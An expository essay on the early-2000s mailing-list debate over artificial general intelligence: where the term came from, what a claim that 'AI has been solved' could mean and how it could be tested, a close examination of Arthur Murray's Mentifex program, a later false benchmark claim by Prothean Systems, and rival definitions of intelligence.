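# Testing the claim that AI has been solved, and what the early-2000s debate meant by general intelligence

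## What were people arguing about, and what would "solved" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle many different kinds of problem, including new ones. Researchers have argued over the exact definition for as long as the term has existed. Much of the early argument took place in the early 2000s on a handful of mailing lists and newsgroups. Participants thought that most work in artificial intelligence (AI) had turned away from the subject, and several of them were building systems that they expected to reach general intelligence within years. One participant, Arthur T. Murray, repeatedly announced that "AI has been solved".

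The claim that AI has been solved can be read in at least four ways, and evidence that would settle one reading can be useless for another. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to specify what they mean before others can check it. Working out what they need to specify takes some history and vocabulary.

### The lists and the people on them

The Extropians list, the oldest and broadest of the mailing lists, belonged to the circle of the Extropy Institute, an organisation of technological optimists. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, said its usual topics were spectacular technology, futuristic science and psychology, anarcho-capitalist ethics and policy for the remote future. He also reported that members repeatedly complained that the list had too little to say about what to do now. In a typical exchange, *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*,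 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated for two weeks whether human beings could understand their posthuman successors. The "singularity" is the point at which self-improving machines would push technical progress beyond anything people can foresee. Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the idea, took part in the discussion.

SL4 was narrower. Its name stands for "shock level four", the top grade on Eliezer Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a view of the future is. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, told the Extropians that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderators and a preference for advanced topics over the basics. According to the SL4 page about its chat room, there was "considerable overlap" between the people who used it and those who used the Extropian one. The AGI list, with archived messages from 2002, was for people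 designing general AI systems. Usenet, the older network of public newsgroups, had its own groups on AI and the philosophy of AI. In most newsgroups, nobody could stop a determined author from posting the same announcement again.

Ben Goertzel was among the most active of the designers. He had co-founded Webmind Inc., whose project to build what he called a "real AI" employed 50 scientists and engineers at its peak. The company failed in late March 2001. *Webmind* (Goertzel, 2001), written the following month, was partly an appeal for new money. He thought that with funding, a first version could be ready in 9 to 24 months. Pei Wang had been the company's first paid employee and its director of research, and Shane Legg had also worked for Goertzel. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur, was building a prototype of his own. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial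 Intelligence, and James Rogers was another regular contributor. Several of these people had a design to promote, which matters when interpreting their verdict on everybody else.

### Why they thought the field had given up

Goertzel passed on Voss's breakdown of everyone working in AI. In it, 80% did not believe in general intelligence, only in a large collection of specific skills. Of those who did believe in it, 80% thought it was impossible or very far off. Of the remainder, 80% worked on specialised projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of those still left had the wrong conceptual framework. That leaves 16 people in 10,000, and Voss added that nearly all of them lacked the resources. Goertzel cited no survey for these figures, and the repeated 80% is surely not meant literally. The breakdown is still informative because it separates two reasons for neglecting general intelligence,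 disbelief in the goal and ordinary career incentives.

The more substantial argument was about method. Most researchers assumed that progress on separate parts of intelligence, such as vision or logical inference, would add up to progress on the whole. Goertzel replied that the best way to build one part in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. He blamed slow computers for the field's habit of thinking about the parts separately. He also listed ambitious projects that he said had shrunk. Cyc began as an attempt to write all of common sense down in logic, and ended as a somewhat useful database with a fairly ordinary inference engine. Soar, Allen Newell's problem-solving system, was reduced to experiments within limited domains. Japan's Fifth Generation project did try to put all the pieces together, and when it failed, researchers concluded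 that integration was a bad idea. Goertzel thought the real fault was the lack of a theory of mind.

Voss often met the objection that everyone in AI was working towards general intelligence. Voss (2002) partly agreed in *Essentials of general intelligence*, arguing that specialised research would eventually converge with general research, but that the route would be long and inefficient without deliberate guidance. So the two camps disagreed mainly about whether researchers needed to pursue general intelligence deliberately.

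These people had a stake in the argument, but others shared their view. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) opens with a remark from an interview with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) also describes the founders' goal of general intelligence, and says that after many valiant efforts the field had "largely settled for" less. Goertzel was one of its twelve authors, so this is more a restatement than a confirmation. However, Goertzel and Pennachin also noticed academic interest rising during the three years in which they put their book together, with several small workshops on "Human-Level Intelligence".

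### Narrow AI, general AI and the origin of a term

The community used the term "narrow AI" for the systems it was reacting against, which do one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing but play chess unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Adams and colleagues add IBM's Watson, which defeated two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Watson covered far more subjects than Deep Blue, but adapting its technology to insurance or call-centre work would still have required programmers, and people to score the relevant data.

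The two kinds therefore differ in what work a new task requires and who has to do it. For Voss, general intelligence lay in the ability to acquire and improve skills, however few the system starts with. He allowed for degrees, from hard-wired responses to the flexibility of a dog to that of a person. He also conceded that, all other things being equal, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness.

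The phrase "artificial general intelligence" predates this community's use of it. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, used it in a warning about arms races. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that can take over wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He was interested in how the balance of power changes when a war machine no longer depends on people.

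The term spread through a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalled that he thought the book's provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The editors saw drawbacks in "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using, because it implied that existing systems were "weak" and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The new term also echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

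Documents from the time support the outline of this account but correct some details. Goertzel (2002), *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System*, is a questionnaire to help designers compare their approaches. A copy dated 20 May 2002 already uses both "artificial general intelligence" and "AGI". The change of title took longer than Goertzel's recollection suggests. Voss still called the book *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* in August 2002, and so did Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The nature of academia*, on 7 November. The phrase was evidently first in the subtitle and later became the title. Goertzel remembered the book coming out in 2005, but its copyright page gives 2007. The editors write in the preface that this body of work "has not been given a name before". That may be true of their research programme, but the phrase was ten years old by then.

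### Definition, criterion, test

People still had no agreed way to tell whether someone had built general intelligence, even after it had a new name. This problem involves several distinct questions, and fitness to drive is a familiar example for separating them.

| Term | Meaning | Fitness to drive |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A statement of what the quality is | The ability to control a car safely in ordinary traffic, including situations the driver has never met |
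| Criterion | A stated condition that a candidate must meet to count as having the quality | Forty minutes on public roads without a dangerous error |
| Test | A procedure whose result people take as evidence that the candidate does or does not meet the criterion | One drive with an examiner on a particular morning |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing candidates | The same filmed hazards for everyone, with points for spotting each one early |
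| Construct validity | The degree to which a test measures the quality that its users say it measures | How closely a pass goes with safe driving afterwards |

A learner who has memorised the examiner's usual route may pass and still be dangerous at an unfamiliar junction. The examiner marked the drive correctly and the learner met the criterion, but the test lacked construct validity. Someone who objects that the drive took place in daylight, and that a fit driver must also manage at night, is disputing the criterion itself, which more test results will not settle.

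Designers of general AI had no equivalent of a driver-licensing authority to set one criterion for everybody. Goertzel defined intelligence in terms of achieving complex goals, and he listed six goals for the first version of Webmind, including conversing in simple English and predicting economic and financial data. He thought these were complex enough for the program to count as intelligent, but he wrote, "Ultimately this is a subjective decision." A sceptic could have watched Webmind achieve all six goals and still disagreed, without either of them being wrong about the facts.

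A decade later, Adams and colleagues thought human abilities were too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of general intelligence to be practical, so they settled for a broad goal. But they insisted that anyone testing a system specify the system, its tasks and its environment well, because otherwise even a convincing demonstration is very hard for others to repeat or compare with a rival's. They also wanted an open environment, which, like the unfamiliar junction, keeps the system from relying on a fixed library of objects and events.

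### Four things that "solved" can mean

Someone who says that AI has been solved may mean that a correct theory of intelligence exists. In the mathematical version of this claim, AI is "solved in theory" if somebody has specified a design that would be intelligent given enough computing power. Marcus Hutter sought this kind of result with his model AIXI. Goertzel and Pennachin thought that such work gave a reasonable formal account of the goal but no practical way to reach it. The claim doesn't require a running machine, but it does require a proof that the design does what its author claims and an argument that the quantity in the proof deserves to be called intelligence. Other theories describe how minds are organised, with a diagram of modules and how information passes between them. No proof can establish a theory of this kind, so its author has to derive predictions from it that could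 turn out wrong.

Or the speaker may mean that a program exists and needs only to grow. The community called such a program "seed AI". Voss described it as a system with a small, carefully chosen set of initial abilities that it extends through its own learning. Goertzel likewise planned to begin with a "Baby Webmind" and teach it. This kind of claim is hard to check early on. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: rambling question on AI*, granted that the modules of a working but very crude general intelligence might be "talking to each other" while the whole did nothing interesting. An observer would see much the same in a program that was never going to work. The useful evidence is therefore a record over time of the program gaining abilities that nobody coded, without its programmers intervening. The claimant also has to say how much teaching, time and hardware the growth requires, because otherwise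 they can always say that a stalled program needs a little longer.

A third reading is that a machine matches people in behaviour. In the Turing test, a program tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Goertzel thought the test useless as a guide to development, but he accepted its theoretical point that a program able to act like a human should count as equally intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. Testing this claim means comparing the machine with people on the same tasks, including tasks its builders did not see beforehand. The claim also has to specify which people the machine matches and over what range of behaviour. Deep Blue had beaten the best adult players in the world at chess, and Watson had done so at Jeopardy!, but Adams and colleagues remarked that both machines lacked the basic common sense of a typical five-year-old.

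Finally, "solved" can mean that a machine can do people's work. Gubrud's 1997 definition is of this type, and so is the criterion that Adams and colleagues took from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field. Nilsson wrote in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply that most of the tasks people do for pay could be automated. The relevant evidence is which jobs employers can hand over, at what cost and error rate, and with how much human supervision. However, thousands of narrow programs, each built for its own job, could in principle produce the same evidence, whereas Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could be taught any of those jobs. To support a claim about general intelligence, the evidence has to show one system learning job after job and include the hours that engineers spent adapting it to each.

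## Could Arthur Murray's claim to have solved AI be tested?

Arthur Murray, an independent programmer in Seattle who posted as Mentifex, announced that AI had been solved. He also made many smaller claims about a program that anyone could run. Readers could check several of these in a few minutes, but the announcement itself contained almost nothing they could check.

### The announcements

In *Know Thyself*, Murray (1981) presented a theory of the mind as a set of parallel memory channels, one for each sense, in which every moment of experience fills a thin slice. He invited readers "to refute it if it is erroneous". He started programming on a Commodore Amiga in 1993 and reported the program's first "thought" late in 1994. He spent 1998 rewriting it in the programming language Forth, and in 2001 he moved it to JavaScript so that people could run it in a web browser by clicking a link. This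 history comes from a manual he wrote some years later, Mentifex, *User Manual of MindForth Artificial Intelligence for Robots*.

On 19 July 2002, Mentifex (2002) told the Extropians in *Announcing AI Singularity* that the singularity had already begun and that "it's just hard to see". The program's built-in knowledge had grown to 36 different English words, which he had put into one 37-word sentence. The night before, he had added modules for negated sentences, which he thought made the program "a prototypical reasoning machine". The day after the announcement, *Friendly Seed AI User Manual* (Mentifex, 2002) explained how to run the program in Internet Explorer or save a copy to disk.

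A year later, Murray made a larger claim. Aozotorp (2003), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) has been solved*, copied the title's words from Murray's website to Usenet, and Murray joined the discussion the same morning. He said that AI had been solved "in three ways": by his Concept-Fiber Theory of Mind, by the source code of a program called Mind-1.1, and by his textbook, *AI4U*. He asked readers to throw out all the traditional textbooks. In September, Murray (2003), in *Standards in Artificial Intelligence*, made the more modest claim that AI had been solved "in theory and in primitive, free AI source code". Both times he cited message 3829 in SL4's archive for May 2002, which he described as a review by Goertzel.

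### How the program worked

The program stored its knowledge in three arrays, which are numbered lists in memory. One array held concepts, another held entries for English words, and an "auditory" array held the words' spellings as a stand-in for their sounds. Tags linked the arrays. For example, the concept of a robot had a tag leading to the English entry for "robots", which had a tag leading to the stored spelling. Murray set the tags for the starting vocabulary by hand, and the program created tags for any new words it received later.

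Murray explained the main loop in *AI Textbook Algorithm Steps*, a guide for programmers who wanted to write versions of their own. The program first clears its memory and loads the starting vocabulary. It then runs through six modules, again and again:

1. Security gives the human programmer a place for controls and diagnostic checks.
2. Sensorium reads what the user types. If nobody types anything, the program skips this step.
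3. Emotion is an empty placeholder, put here because Murray thought feelings should influence thoughts.
4. Think produces a sentence.
5. Volition, for choosing actions, is another placeholder.
6. Motorium, for moving a robot's limbs, is a placeholder too.

Suppose a user types "robots make tools". For each new word, the program creates a concept and an English entry. When it reaches Think, a module for English selects a sentence pattern, usually subject, verb, object. If the verb has a marker for "not", the program uses the negative version that Murray added in July 2002. If it has just encountered something new, it produces a question.

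The program fills the pattern using a technique called spreading activation. Each concept has a level of activity, and an active concept raises the level of the concepts linked to it. For example, "robots" might activate "make", which might then activate "tools". Until late 2001, the program activated all three words of a sentence together. Murray then changed it so that each word helped select the next. He considered this far more powerful because the sentence took shape as the program produced it.

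The program's memory eventually fills up. An earlier release stopped when this happened, but from January 2002 a module called Rejuvenate discarded the oldest entries, except for the protected starting vocabulary, so the program could keep running. Murray called the program "immortal" for this reason.

### Which of the claims could fail?

A claim is testable if someone can describe in advance an observation that would show it to be wrong. Murray's announcements contain at least six claims, some much more testable than others.

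| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The program handles negated sentences | It rejects "robots do not make people", or later drops the "not" |
| It starts with 36 different English words | A different count in the source code |
| It is "immortal" | It halts when its memory is full |
| The human mind works as Murray's theory describes | Evidence that people's memories change after they form |
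| The program is a seed that will grow into a mind | None that Murray named: he gave no date, no ability and no amount of hardware |
| AI has been solved | None that Murray named |

Murray made the negation claim easy to test. He suggested typing "robots make tools" and then "robots do not make people", and he warned that the program had to be given a verb in a positive sentence before it could handle the negative one. Stating a limitation beforehand is good practice because nobody can then invent it afterwards to excuse a failure. The browser version also spared testers from having to compile the Forth version. In March 2000 Graeme Dunbar had complained, in a mailing-list exchange headed *Mind.Forth*, that he still could not get the Forth version to compile after fixing many errors.

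Passing the negation test would show that the program could store and produce sentences containing "not", but it would not show reasoning. To test for reasoning, someone could type "robots make tools", then "robots do not make tools", and look for any sign that the program treated the two as incompatible. Fourteen months after he called the program a reasoning machine, Murray himself indicated that it could not yet reason with syllogisms. When a critic asked him how an intelligent agent reasons abstractly, he replied, "Syllogistic reasoning is the next step", provided that he obtained funding. Syllogisms are among the simplest kinds of formal reasoning. An example is that if all robots are machines and all machines need power, then all robots need power.

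Murray's theory of mind could also be refuted, at least in part. In 1981 he wrote that the links between memories can "never after be disconnected or altered", and that short-term and permanent memory occupy the same physical place in the brain. Neuroscientists could look for evidence against either statement. But he also asked readers to judge several of his assertions by the model as a whole rather than by arguments about the particular point, which makes it hard to refute the theory by disproving any one of them. Even a program that ran perfectly would not confirm the theory, because the human brain might work in some other way.

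The claim about a seed is harder to test. Evidence for it would be abilities that nobody coded, but Murray himself supplied every gain he announced in 2002 by writing the parser and the negation modules and choosing the 36 words. In the thread that Aozotorp started, Murray said that supercomputers would be needed to handle all the data, but he didn't say how much data or how large a computer, so a program that had not grown by 2004 would not have refuted his claim.

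Murray proposed his own test in *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Programming*, writing that the "test of good AI programming is viability out on the wild Web". People can count a program's copies and adaptations, and in September 2003 he listed pages for versions in nine programming languages, from C++ to Visual Basic, though some were little more than starter code. But the count measures how willing people are to copy a program, so a popular program without intelligence, such as a screensaver, would also do well.

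Murray said AI had been solved in three ways, but the textbook described the other two, the theory and the source code, so its existence adds no evidence for either. He also said that the singularity was hard to see, so readers who saw no sign of it were seeing what he had told them to expect. To make the headline claim that "AI has been solved" testable, he would have had to name something that his program would be able to do by a certain date only if he was right.

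Without such a commitment, Murray revised his claim in later manuals. In *JavaScript Artificial Intelligence (JSAI)* he described the code in the 2002 textbook as "bug-ridden" and "not-yet-functional". This was a serious concession about one of the three ways, although he made it to recommend the improved version. In the Forth manual, he moved the arrival of "genuine" artificial intelligence to 7 June 2006, when the program stopped producing "spurious associations of gibberish", and then dated "AI-Complete" to 22 January 2008.

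In June 2006 Murray got the program to combine the activity coming from a subject with the activity coming from a verb, which was a real improvement in its own terms. In a sample session he posted later, under the heading *Inching closer on the Singularity Clock*, the user types sentences such as "tom writes jokes", "ben writes books" and "jerry writes rants", and can then enter a subject and a verb as a query. To complete "jerry writes" correctly, the program needs the activity from both words, because "writes" by itself leads equally well to jokes, books and rants. When Murray said in 2003 that AI had been solved in source code, the program could not yet reliably choose the right object for a three-word sentence.

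Even in the later manual, Murray's proposed proof that the program thinks was to run it and watch it think. He conceded that the thinking was "very primitive indeed". People who disagree about what thinking is can watch the same program run and still disagree about whether it thinks.

### What his critics asked for

Murray's readers mostly ignored the test sentences and argued about the word "intelligence" or about his design. When someone on Usenet in July 2003 asked how artificial intelligence differs from true intelligence, Rick Russell answered that he did not think there was a universally agreed definition. Pete Kirkham joked that AI is the hope that a computer can do something only a human can do, and that it becomes software engineering once the computer does it. If "AI" means whatever machines cannot do yet, as the joke implies, any claim to have solved it is false by definition,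 whatever the program does. Most of the thread then turned into jokes about acronyms.

The most detailed reply came that September from David B. Held, who answered Murray in *Standards in Artificial Intelligence* on a newsgroup for C++ programmers. Held was often abusive, but he described two things that would change his mind. Murray could show that his theory had predicted a new fact about intelligence that experiments or studies of neurological patients later confirmed, or he could build something at least as intelligent as existing projects. Held's example of such a project was Cog, a humanoid robot built on the principle that an AI needs a body. The first test is better, because a comparison with Cog would need an agreed scale of intelligence, and neither man had one.

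Held summed up his view of the design in three words or so: "Brittle. Language-specific. Non-scalable." Each objection can be turned into an experiment:

- To test for brittleness, a user could misspell a word or change the order of a sentence. Murray did not dispute this objection. He agreed that the program was "precariously brittle" and said that someone had to build a brittle mind before cleverer people could make it robust.
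- To test whether the program depended on English, a user could type in German. Murray answered that his theory allowed for several grammars and vocabularies in one mind, and referred Held to diagrams in the textbook.
- To test whether it scaled, someone could load 10,000 words in place of 36 and measure the speed and quality of the output. Murray expected scale to come once enough freelance programmers had joined the project.

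Murray's answers on language and scale were about what the design would make possible later. They might have been right, but they described work still to be done, which seems inconsistent with his announcement that AI had been solved.

Held also offered a one-line program that prints "Hello, world!" and described it in the style of Mentifex. He wrote that it had a speech engine and an unfailingly cheerful temperament, and that it was clearly self-aware because it addressed others as distinct from itself. He was criticizing the habit of inferring an ability from a module's name. Three of the six modules in Murray's main loop were empty, and a diagram of the loop would look the same if all six were empty.

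But inspecting a design only works if the inspector knows what a correct design looks like. Held believed that the brain is a collection of special-purpose devices, and that researchers should model one concrete problem at a time. By that standard, Goertzel's attempt to build an integrated mind was also a mistake, and so were most of the projects on the AGI list. Yudkowsky admitted to the Extropians in early 2002 that the body of established theory was "almost-nonexistent". He did not even rule out that a large enough database of yes-or-no questions might produce general intelligence, although he thought it was probably the worst AI theory in history. In the same message, he said that Murray was the only person he would feel confident calling an AI crackpot. With so little established theory, that confidence had to come mainly from his own sense of what a mind requires.

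### Putting Goertzel's questions to the program

Goertzel's questionnaire for designers makes inspection more orderly. It has well over a hundred questions about how a system does something, so a designer can't answer them with just a label. Murray's documentation and his replies to Held are enough to answer some of them.

Goertzel asked how a system forms new concepts. Murray's program formed one whenever it encountered a new word, which is a definite answer but seems to leave no place for the "unnamed concepts" elsewhere on the list. Goertzel also asked what determines when a system forgets an item. The answer is again clear, since the program forgot its oldest entries first.

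The program does much worse at representing knowledge. The list covers "not", "or", "and" and "implies", rules such as "if something is a dog, then it has fur", and beliefs about beliefs, such as "Pei believes the Earth is flat". According to the Forth manual, early releases accepted only subject-verb-object sentences and their negations. A user therefore could not have entered the rule about dogs or seen the program apply it to a particular dog.

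Other questions from Goertzel concern parts of the system that were only placeholders. He asked how goals guide the system's processes, but Volition was empty. He also asked how the system senses its own internal state, which would presumably have been a job for Emotion, but that was empty too. As for how the system carries out deduction, Murray's answer to Held was that this came next. Goertzel also asked how much memory and processing power a design would need to reach roughly human-level intelligence, and said that rough estimates would do for his quantitative questions about a system's parameters. Even a rough estimate from Murray would have given the claim about a seed some content.

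The questionnaire exposes gaps in the program without requiring anyone to agree on a definition of intelligence, but it cannot do much more. An imaginative designer could answer every question on paper and still have a system that does nothing when run. Goertzel also set no pass mark, and he conceded that the questionnaire was biased towards his own approach.

### A claim precise enough to be wrong

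More than twenty years after Murray's announcements, a group called Prothean Systems declared that it had "surpassed AGI" and created "emergent general intelligence". This is as vague as "AI has been solved", but the group supported it with a more specific claim. It said its system had solved all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in 0.887 seconds. ARC-AGI-2 is one of a series of puzzle benchmarks that test how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems.

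A critic could refute this claim without running the system. The published description of ARC-AGI-2 lists 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, so there is no set of 400 tasks to solve. The description also contradicts Prothean's statement that the benchmark came with no training data. Prothean told researchers who wanted to check the result to download the tasks from an address that did not exist, and it had not published the code they were supposed to use.

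The critic showed that the result could not have happened as Prothean reported it, which is more than anyone could show about Murray's headline claim. This does not establish how well the system would have done on the real tasks, and it might have solved some of them. Prothean could also have corrected its mistake by publishing the code and a score on the 120 evaluation tasks, and others could then have checked that score.

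Several of the group's other claims were just as open to testing. It advertised a demonstration that worked with "no servers" and "zero uploads", but typing a question into it sent two queries to Wikipedia and ten messages to an online database. Its white paper gave a formula for the depth of a type of branching tree used to store data. Under that formula, a tree with six nodes would have a depth of eight, but a tree that deep needs at least nine nodes.

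Reading the code was also more conclusive here than it had been for Murray's program, because the labels described specific functions. Prothean's "semantic bridging" was supposed to connect two concepts through their meanings. The code counted the letters in the two words, took the last digit of the total as a measure of similarity, and used that digit to set how many words it took from the start of a fixed list. "Love" and "hate" therefore get the same five connecting words as "soup" and "jazz", beginning with "system", "design" and "architecture".

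## What did the debaters mean by general intelligence?

Anyone who calls Murray's program unintelligent has some idea of what intelligence is. His fellow list members had many such ideas and wrote down several as definitions in 2001 and 2002. Some of these definitions are based on what a system achieves, and others on how it does so, such as whether it learned its methods or whether its parts are organised in the right way.

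*On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Wang, gives a compact notation for this divide. It describes any agent by three sequences: its perceptions (P), internal states (S) and actions (A). A definition then states in what respects a computer C must resemble a human H. The strictest kind requires P<sub>C</sub> ≈ P<sub>H</sub>, S<sub>C</sub> ≈ S<sub>H</sub> and A<sub>C</sub> ≈ A<sub>H</sub>, so the machine must go through states similar to those of a brain. A purely behavioural definition drops the condition on S, so the machine's internal states can be of any kind.

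### Judging a system by its results

On 10 September 2001, J. R. Molloy, a regular on the Extropians list, wrote in *Working Definition of Intelligence* (Molloy, 2001): "Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and answer questions." He wanted a working definition for discussing the kind of AI that Stephen Hawking had said would dominate human intelligence. His definition leaves out what happens inside the system, which is consistent with his email signature listing consciousness, mind and free will as "useless hypotheses".

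The following January, an argument about consciousness on the same list was making no progress, and Colin Hales tried to clarify it with a set of linked definitions. In *Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, Hales (2002) defined intelligence as what enables a system's memory and reasoning to "recognise novelty and/or extrapolate novelty from experience", and then to learn. This definition is partly based on results, since an observer can see whether a system copes with something new, but it also requires the system to have memory and reasoning structures, and to learn afterwards.

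In *intelligence*, Goertzel (2002) replied on 20 January that he preferred the definition "The ability to achieve a variety of complex goals in complex environments." He also offered a version that left out the environments. In his March essay *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, Goertzel (2002) traced the idea to his 1993 book and explained that intelligence comes in degrees. Other things being equal, a system is more intelligent if the goals it can achieve are more complex in total, or if it can achieve them in a more complex set of environments.

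"Other things being equal" leaves many comparisons open. A dog pursues many moderately complex goals in a messy world, while Deep Blue pursued one very demanding goal on a chessboard. Judging which is more intelligent requires deciding how much weight to give variety relative to difficulty. Goertzel thought a mathematical account of complexity would make the definition rigorous, but he admitted that it would be hard to connect to an IQ test, because such accounts rely on "slippery things like Universal Turing Machines". In the March essay he added that the formal version involved several arbitrary decisions, and that nobody had yet used it for a calculation or a proof.

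Goertzel's reply made Hales notice that he had not really considered "measureability" in his own definition. He thought he should, because a standard against which to "calibrate" an AI would be useful. He imagined an AI watching over a tank farm in Siberia. He did not want it to be overly conscious or have unsuitable goals, so he hoped for a sliding scale of consciousness and sentience that would let designers fit a system to its work.

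By August 2002 Hales was inclined not to define or measure intelligence. He had come to think that any intelligence test becomes a test of communication unless it uses standardised goals in a shared symbolic language. Even then, an AI with very different senses would probably not have human goals, so its score might mean little. He suggested giving people a dog's intelligence test, such as counting how many repetitions they need to learn a trick. The result would reflect what dog owners want from dogs. This problem of construct validity is most serious for machines that differ greatly from people. It matters less when the claim is that a machine can do human work, because human goals are then the right ones to test.

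### The competent fungus

Molloy answered Goertzel within hours. He thought the definition was a good one for competence but not for intelligence: "A competent fungus can achieve a variety of complex goals in complex environments". He added that the fungus could do so with or without an intelligent mycologist.

The argument works only if a fungus meets Goertzel's definition but is not intelligent. Someone defending the definition could dispute either claim.

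The first premise is less secure than it looks. A biologist may find it convenient to say that a fungus has the goals of spreading through dead wood, digesting it and releasing spores, but someone could equally say that a river has the goal of reaching the sea. Without a rule for what counts as a goal, almost anything can fit the definition. The goals must also be complex, and complicated chemistry doesn't make them so, because a complicated mechanism can serve a simple goal.

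On the second premise, Goertzel could accept that a fungus has a very small amount of intelligence, since he treated intelligence as a matter of degree. Voss similarly put thermostats and molluscs at the bottom of a scale of complexity, though he remarked that in most contexts they do not deserve the label "intelligent". This answer is consistent, but it means that whether something counts as intelligent depends on where the line is drawn. Anyone claiming to have solved AI would then have to specify how far up the scale a machine must be.

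Molloy's own definition has some of the same trouble. A fungus that grows around a stone to reach food has solved a problem. He could exclude the fungus because it cannot answer questions, but that rule would also exclude dogs and human infants, and it would admit a pocket calculator, which correctly answers questions about arithmetic. Both definitions need a list of the goals, problems or questions that count, and neither man gave one.

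The next morning Lorrey (2002), in *Re: intelligence*, quoted the fungus objection but didn't address it. He proposed a new definition, "The need to know or understand," which was the fourth from four people in about four days. He saw intelligence as an instinctual drive whose strength determined how extensively a brain wired itself for understanding. That definition excludes the fungus and Deep Blue, but it also makes intelligence a motive instead of an ability, so a curious person who understood nothing would count as intelligent.

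Members of the list had already discussed definitions of intelligence in December 1998, when Christopher Whipple defined it in terms of choosing between methods of reaching a goal and Samael (1998) answered with "The ability to recognise patterns and extrapolate from them." Psychologists could not have settled the matter for them, because their definitions also differed. The University of Illinois' *Definitions of Intelligence* includes Lewis Terman's "ability to carry out abstract thinking" from 1921 and Walter Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" from the same year, and people can have one of these without much of the other.

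### Judging a system by how it learns

Peter Voss started by defining intelligence much as Goertzel did, as an entity's ability to achieve goals. But in August 2002 he defined *general* intelligence as "the ability to learn anything (in principle)", and he required this learning to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. An autonomous system learns from its senses and its own experiments. Goal-directed learning also involves ignoring most of the data the world supplies. Adaptive learning builds new knowledge on old and revises it when circumstances change.

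Suppose one machine is programmed with fifty trades but cannot learn another, while a second starts with none but learns a new one every month. When both machines are new, the first ranks higher under Goertzel's definition and the second under Voss's. To apply Voss's definition, an examiner would therefore have to watch a system over time and know what its makers had built in at the start.

Pei Wang went further in the same direction. He had been defending his definition since the 1990s, and he restated it on the AGI list on 15 May 2007, in a message that Tintner (2007) quoted in full when replying. Intelligence, he wrote, is "the ability to adapt and work with insufficient knowledge and resources". He spelled out what this requires of a system:

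- it has only finite computing capacity;
- it is open to observations and tasks that it has not met before;
- it responds in real time;
- it learns from experience.

Under this definition, whether a result is intelligent depends on how it was produced. According to Wang, an algorithm that finds the best solution by checking every possibility is not intelligent. Neither is a system whose design assumes that it will have all the resources it needs, "no matter how great the result is". He gave the example of Windows XP, which could do far more than Windows 3.1 but did not seem more intelligent to him. He accepted that intelligence comes in degrees, but not that every system must therefore have at least a little of it.

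Wang's definition fits the common feeling that looking up an answer is different from working it out. But an observer cannot tell from the answer alone which one a system did. Applying the definition therefore requires evidence about the system's history, training and resource limits, and if its maker keeps these private, outsiders may be unable to judge.

James Rogers raised a more basic objection to talk of learning. In October 2002, Goertzel passed on to SL4 some claims from a new book, including that intelligent behaviour cannot be programmed and must be learned. Rogers (2002), in *New Singularity-relevant book*, called this nonsensical and thought it confused intelligence with knowledge. He argued that a machine can learn facts and skills, but it must already be intelligent to learn anything, so intelligence must be "an intrinsic property of the system". He also thought that people obviously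 could program intelligent behaviour, although relying on human programmers became less wise as the learning tasks grew more complex.

Rogers was right that a machine needs some initial ability before it can learn. A blank disk learns nothing, however much data someone copies onto it. But his objection applies to the claim that a machine acquires intelligence by learning, whereas Voss and Wang claimed that intelligence largely consists of the ability to learn. Voss's seed AI would start from hand-coded abilities, which is close to what Rogers called the "bootstrap portion" of the work. The remaining dispute is over how much has to be built in, and Yudkowsky thought a great deal did.

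### Yudkowsky's supersystem

Yudkowsky (2002) gave the most detailed account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long chapter written for Goertzel and Pennachin's book. He described intelligence as a "supersystem" of many interdependent subsystems, each specialised for a job inside the mind, and compared them to organs. The heart is specialised for supplying oxygen to the rest of the body, not for running down prey, and the body does not work at all without it. He therefore rejected the search for a single principle of intelligence, such as logic or parallel processing, as "physics envy".

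His theory has five levels of organisation, each built on the one below:

1. **Code** is the source code and data structures that programmers handle directly. The human equivalent is neurons and their circuits.
2. **Sensory modalities** are systems such as sight and hearing. They come closest to being hardwired, so programmers can reasonably write them by hand. A visual system detects edges, shading and motion, but it has no built-in knowledge of particular things such as butterflies.
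3. **Concepts** are patterns that the mind abstracts from experience, stores for the long term and reuses. Someone who has the concept "red" can apply it to a mental image of grass and imagine red grass.
4. **Thoughts** are temporary structures of concepts, typically in the form of a sentence. Each one builds or alters a mental image, and the mind then discards it.
5. **Deliberation** is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something in pursuit of a goal.

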